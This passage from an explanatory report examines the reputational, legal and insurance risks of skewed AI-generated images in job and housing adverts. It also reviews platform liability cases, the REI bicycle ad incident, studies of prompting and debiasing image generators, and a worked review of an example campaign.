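Researchers often estimate the cost of a scandal with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the wider market would predict. If $R_c$ is the company's return on the day of the news and $R_m$ the market's, the unexplained part is

$$\text{abnormal return}=R_c-(\alpha+\beta R_m)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose that $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ is 1.2. If the market falls 1% and the share falls 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. For a share that often moves 2% in a day for no clear reason, this would be poor evidence of harm. The method works best when bad news is sudden and large and arrives on its own, but criticism of an advert usually builds over several days.

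Sales data can measure reputational harm more directly than angry posts do. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) studied the food company Goya, whose chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks, although anyone judging by the angry posts would have expected them to fall.

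Bud Light is the main counterexample. In 2023 the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer, and conservative customers boycotted it. Its owner's American revenue fell 10.5% in the second quarter, and Bud Light lost its place as the country's best-selling beer. The boycott was probably unusually effective because many of Bud Light's customers were conservative and could easily switch to a similar beer. They were reacting against inclusion, so a company can't assume that a more varied cast removes all commercial risk.

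Research suggests that inclusive advertising usually increases sales. In a 2024 study of 392 brands for the Unstereotype Alliance, an industry group convened by UN Women, brands with more inclusive advertising had short-term sales about 3.5% higher and longer-term sales about 16% higher. The alliance promotes this kind of advertising, and its members include large advertisers such as Unilever. The comparison also cannot show that inclusive advertising caused the higher sales, since well-managed brands might be better both at selling and at choosing whom to show. Even if inclusive advertising caused the whole difference, that difference would reflect much more than the demographic mix of a few generated pictures.

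### What companies tell investors

Large American companies increasingly name AI as a danger to their reputation in Form 10-K, the annual filing in which they must describe material risks. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) examined filings available by 15 August 2025 from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. It found that 72% named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Reputation was the most common concern, named by 38%, or roughly 190 companies. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) later put the overall share for 2025 at 83%.

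Few of these warnings seem to be about images. Among reputational risks, 45 companies named AI projects that fail to deliver, 42 named mistakes in consumer-facing AI and 24 named privacy. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) also lists bias and fairness among the concerns. Much of that concern may be about decisions rather than images, since The Conference Board links fairness to financial and health care companies, which make decisions about loans and treatment.

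Disclosing a risk also doesn't mean that a company has suffered a loss. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of these warnings "inherently defensive". Investors may sue a company that leaves out a risk if the danger materialises, while adding a paragraph costs almost nothing. The rise from 12% to 83% therefore shows that AI has become a standard item in these filings, but it doesn't measure how often AI has damaged reputations.

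### Shoppers, applicants and staff

One could reasonably conclude that most advertising controversies pass without lasting damage. Guess's revenue grew, Resilia kept selling oregano and Goya's sales were back to normal within weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that Google withdrew an advert for its Gemini chatbot during the 2024 Olympics although it was doing well compared with other Olympic adverts. These cases also made the news, while most skewed images probably attract no criticism, so a list of backlashes exaggerates the risk of publishing a skewed image.

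The best objection to this evidence is that it mostly concerns shoppers, who make a different kind of decision from job applicants. Someone buying jeans may glance at the model and then think about price and fit. An engineer choosing an employer may study its careers page for signs of how people like her would fare there, and she may not consider the company again for years. Staff also have a stake in the pictures, which are meant to represent them. At the Labor Department, some of the concern came from colleagues, who could not have expressed it by boycotting a product.

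A loss of applicants could also go unnoticed. Suppose that the example campaign's employer would normally receive 1,000 applications for engineering jobs, 280 of them from women, and that its 24 pictures of men deter one woman in ten. It would receive 252 applications from women out of 972, so their share would fall from 28% to

$$\frac{252}{972}\approx25.9\%$$

A change of about two points is within normal variation for a group this size. The employer would have lost 28 candidates without receiving an angry comment or seeing any effect on its sales.

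This possibility makes the reply plausible but doesn't prove it. Avery's experiments support it for race, but the evidence that pictures deter women is weaker, and the figure of one in ten is invented. An ordinary engineering firm is unlikely to face a viral scandal over its careers page, and any scandal would probably be short. Losing some good applicants every year is a more credible harm.

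## Who answers for a skewed picture, and what checks reduce the exposure

The organisation that publishes a skewed picture usually bears the loss, even if another company made or altered it. Others in the chain may share the legal responsibility:

| Party | Main rules that reach it | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Discrimination law, advertising codes, AI labelling rules | An ordinary reader would see no preference, and hiring was fair |
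| Advertising agency | British equality law, the American housing clause | For an American job advert, it is neither the employer nor an employment agency |
| Publisher | British equality law, the American housing clause | It reasonably relied on the advertiser, or no single advertiser's pictures formed a pattern |
| Online platform | The same rules, plus discrimination law on advert delivery | In the United States, immunity for content that others provide |
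| Maker of the generator | The EU duty to mark generated pictures, and very little discrimination law | It did not publish the picture or fill the job |

### Agencies and publishers

In Britain an agency can count as an advertiser. CIPP's *Guidance on discriminatory advertising*, from the professional body for payroll staff, applies that term to anyone responsible for creating an advert that reaches the public, whether or not they also distribute it. The American housing clause also covers whoever makes an advert, but the American job clauses cover a recruitment agency and generally not a design studio. A studio may still have to pay if its contract with the employer requires it to cover the cost of claims.

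British publishers can be liable too, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission has warned. Older laws such as the *Race Relations Act 1976*, since repealed, gave publishers a defence if they had reasonably relied on the advertiser's statement that an exception made the advert lawful. The Equality Act 2010 has a similar defence for someone who helps another person to discriminate.

This defence is better suited to facts a publisher cannot easily check than to pictures. A newspaper has to trust the advertiser on whether a job in a women's refuge really requires a woman, but it can see for itself that an advert shows 24 white men.

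### When the platform makes the picture

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. It doesn't cover content the platform helped create, which matters now that platforms generate adverts themselves.

On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on whether Section 230 protected Meta in two lawsuits over fraudulent investment adverts on its platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the rulings. In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the images and text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the claimants alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' adverts, and the judge held that Meta was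 immune.

*Bouck* failed in June because federal securities law barred the claims, an obstacle that a job or housing advert would not face. The reasoning on immunity has some earlier support in *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision about fake endorsements, which it drew on (extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). American Banker reports that *Forrest* has reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. But these are trial-court rulings on allegations, and other courts need not follow them.

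The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter give the best argument for the platforms, which is that a generator's output depends on what the user asks for, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This is a reasonable objection to *Bouck*, where the scammers supplied the idea of enormous profits, but it is weaker for a skewed picture. If a recruiter asks for "an engineer at work" and the platform's tool draws a young white man, the tool has added the features a claimant would object to.

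Even without immunity, a platform would be liable only under a law that applies to platforms. The housing clause could cover a platform that generated a series of images showing only white tenants for one landlord. Title VII's advertising clause probably would not cover a platform that did the same with engineers, unless a court treated the platform as an employment agency.

The *Bouck* investors also alleged that Meta had targeted them by race or national origin, in breach of California's Unruh Act, which forbids discrimination by businesses. The judge rejected the claim because they had received the adverts. He distinguished the case from *Liapes*, in which a woman complained that Facebook had withheld adverts from her because of her protected characteristics. Under this reasoning, someone who never sees a job advert has a better Unruh Act claim against the platform than someone who sees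 it and objects to the picture.

### REI's bicycle

A case from June 2026 shows how an advertiser can lose control of a picture. The American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advert for a Van Rysel bicycle, based on a photograph from a professional shoot with the cyclist Amity Rockwell. Carscoops' *Meta’s AI Gave An REI Bike Ad Two Sets Of Handlebars* describes the published version, which had extra handlebars sticking out of the saddle, no left crank and an impossible chain.

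REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalisation tool, which altered the picture. According to PPC Land (2026), the image circulated for about a week before it was removed. REI apologised and left the programme. Meta said that advertisers can review AI-generated content before it runs. Its terms also put the risk on advertisers. Singletracks, a cycling site, quotes a clause in which they acknowledge that output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, offensive, and/or inappropriate".

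The fault was in a bicycle, so the case involved no discrimination. Cyclists noticed it because a bicycle with two sets of handlebars is absurd. If the tool had made Rockwell look younger or lightened her skin, the result could have looked like an ordinary photograph, and the error might have lasted a year instead of a week. She did complain that the tool had altered her face too.

An employer in REI's position would have a believable explanation, but it would be a poor legal defence under any rule that ignores intent. The explanation would also work only once, because an employer that knows about these tools can be expected to check its settings and look at what the public sees.

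### Indemnities and insurance

In 2023, the image-generator makers Adobe, Google and OpenAI began offering to indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, such as an artist's complaint that a generated picture copied her work. An indemnity worded this way does not cover a rejected applicant's discrimination claim. Terms change often, so a buyer should read its own contract and assume it has no cover for discrimination unless the contract clearly provides it.

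Insurance has also become less certain. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. It is optional (Jones Day, 2026), so a company has to check whether its insurer has adopted it. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the new ISO exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

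Employment practices liability insurance normally covers job applicants' discrimination claims. It can cover claims involving generated pictures, because cover usually depends on the kind of claim rather than the technology. But Fenwick reports that several insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to these policies. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that some insurers use to exclude claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence".

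The wording of this exclusion could make a minor piece of evidence expensive for an employer. Suppose a woman sues over a rejected application and her lawyer adds that the careers page showed only generated men. The insurer might argue that the whole claim now involves generative AI. The employer would reply that she is suing over a hiring decision made by people, but it might have to fight its insurer as well as the applicant. Generated pictures carry this risk even when they are demographically balanced, whereas ordinary photographs do not. An employer can ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the exclusion does not apply to illustrations in recruitment material.

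### Asking the generator for diversity

The cheapest correction is to add a general request for diversity to the prompt. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes*, tested this on five generators and five occupations, with ten pictures for each neutral prompt and ten for each prompt that asked for diversity. The results for software engineers varied enormously:

| Generator | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt |
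|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagen 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 43% | 70% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The figures for race count only people whom the annotators labelled Asian, Black or white. Ten pictures are far too few for precise percentages, but the larger swings are hard to attribute to chance. With the diversity prompt, Grok-2's ten engineers went from all men to all women, none of them white. An employer that published those pictures would have replaced one skew with another, and a white man could then complain. In FLUX's images, the share of women among chief executives even fell with the diversity prompt, from 56% to 33%.

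Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, tested the standing instructions that some services give to the language model that interprets users' prompts. They scored skew from 0 to 1, where 0 means equal shares of each group. On neutral job prompts, a fixed instruction to be fair slightly increased the skew in both generators tested, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly changed the skew. Instructions tailored to each prompt worked better, reducing the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, but both generators remained heavily skewed. Across the full set of prompts, the tailored instructions barely reduced the skew in age.

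More elaborate rewriting also has mixed results. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that looks up known stereotypes and revises the prompt until an AI model approves it. With GPT-Image-1, the overall mix moved closer to equal shares for sex and age but further from them for race. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the imbalance by sex rose from 0.04 to 0.18 on the study's scale. The published results for GPT-Image-1 and GPT-5-image are identical in every figure, which suggests a mistake in at least one set.

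Trying several neutral wordings does little to correct the bias either. Gupta and Brown still got almost no images of female engineers, and Balestri found that images still skewed toward white, light-skinned people after rewording.

Specifying each person's sex, race and age gives more direct control, although it creates the legal record discussed earlier. Stating all three matters because Park and colleagues found that naming one trait can make the others more stereotyped. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

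### Correcting the model

Developers can also change how the generator works internally. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that shifts the generator's numerical representation of a prompt towards a chosen group. In the paper's tests on the FLUX generator, the images showed more varied people across several professions.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found a serious weakness in this approach when a picture shows several people. They made 4,500 pictures with each method on each of two generators. On one of them, FLUX, Embedding Arithmetic reduced the racial imbalance across all pictures from 0.748 to 0.079, where 0 means equal shares. But the variety within each picture fell from 0.524 to 0.285, where 1 is the most varied. The method applied the same correction to everyone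 in a scene, so one picture might show four Black nurses and the next four Asian nurses.

Their own method finds each person while the picture is being generated and corrects them separately. Variety within pictures rose to 0.794, and racial imbalance fell to 0.299. Imbalance by sex fell much less, from 0.608 to 0.504. The method also works less well with four or more people, and it would change the group even if a user asked for four male doctors.

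A correction that works on one generator may do little on another. *FairImagen* (2025) reports better balance by sex and race in its own tests, but when Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön rebuilt that method for FLUX, racial imbalance barely changed. Commercial services do not let customers alter the model, so most employers cannot use these techniques and have to judge the pictures they receive.

### Photographs, empty workbenches and human review

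Photographs of real staff avoid the generator's skew, the labelling rules and the AI exclusions in insurance policies. They also let the employer answer a complaint in the best way it can, by saying that these people work there. They won't correct a skewed workforce, though. The employer should also get each person's consent to specific uses, including any alteration by AI, since Rockwell had agreed to a photo shoot but not to having the face in the pictures changed.

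A picture without people, such as a workbench or the view from the office, cannot suggest whom the employer wants. This is probably the best-value check for a small employer, since it costs almost nothing and removes most of the legal risk from the picture. But it loses the benefit that Avery found for Black viewers when an advert showed diversity among supervisors, and a platform can still deliver the advert unevenly.

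Human review catches obvious faults if somebody looks at the final advert, but REI's experience suggests that this doesn't always happen. An automated check is a weak substitute, both in practice and in court. When Meta argued in *Bouck* that software had screened the fraudulent adverts, the judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't claim ignorance on that basis.

Approving pictures one at a time also misses any pattern across the campaign, so somebody has to review the whole set. No study appears to have tested whether such reviews reduce complaints or claims, so the argument for them is based on how the skew arises and how courts judge repetition.

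A campaign review has to look beyond the overall share of men and women. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) made 250 pictures with GPT Image 2 from prompts based on university courses. Calculated from their counts, men made up 93% of the people shown alone, 52% of those in groups, and 61% overall. A marketing department that checked only the overall figure would miss that almost everyone shown alone was a man.

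### Reviewing the example campaign

The example campaign's employer can start by collecting all 40 pictures as the public saw them, including any versions that a platform altered, with the dates and places of publication. It then counts the people by job and compares each count with a benchmark, here the share of women among local applicants. The breakdown by job and the benchmarks are invented:

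| Job | Pictures | Women shown | Benchmark | Women expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 0 | 28% | 5.6 |
| Managers | 4 | 0 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Cleaners | 12 | 10 | 45% | 5.4 |
| Receptionists | 4 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | | 15.8 |

The total is short by only about two women because the campaign shows about seven too few among the engineers and managers and about five too many among the cleaners and receptionists. The employer should repeat the count for apparent race and age, and for rank within any group picture. New York, London and Dublin may also need different benchmarks.

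Next, the employer looks at when the pictures appeared. It published two pictures of engineers and managers a month, which made 12 by the end of June. If women made up 28% of the people drawn, the chance of 12 men in a row would be only about 2%. The employer would therefore have caught the problem halfway through the year if it had reviewed the pictures every six months.

The last step is to replace pictures and record why. Each part of the review reduces some legal risks and may increase others:

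| Step | Risk it lowers | Risk it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Collect every published version | Unnoticed alterations by a platform | The employer can no longer say it did not know which people were synthetic |
| Count by job and rank | Claims that the pictures indicate a preference, and complaints about harmful stereotypes | The count documents the pattern for a claimant |
| Compare with a benchmark | Accusations of fabricated diversity | The benchmark looks like a quota if managers also use it for hiring |
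| Check repetition over time | American claims based on a long series | The dates show how long the pattern lasted |
| Replace pictures and record the reasons | Claims of intent, and punitive damages | Prompts that name a race may support a claim by someone from another group |

The main legal objection to doing a review at all is that it creates a written record. In an American lawsuit the claimant can usually demand the employer's documents, and a spreadsheet headed "women shown: 0" would be strong evidence for the claimant. Having a lawyer direct the review may keep some of the advice confidential, but it would not keep the pictures from the claimant.

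The objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone can count the people on a public careers page. The spreadsheet mainly adds proof that the employer knew about the pattern, and when. That proof helps an employer that replaced the pictures within a week or two. It could badly hurt one that left them up, since the judge in the Macklowe case refused punitive damages partly because the landlord had not been reckless. The employer should decide before the review who has the authority and budget to replace the pictures, because a review that nobody can act on will mostly produce evidence for anyone suing the employer.
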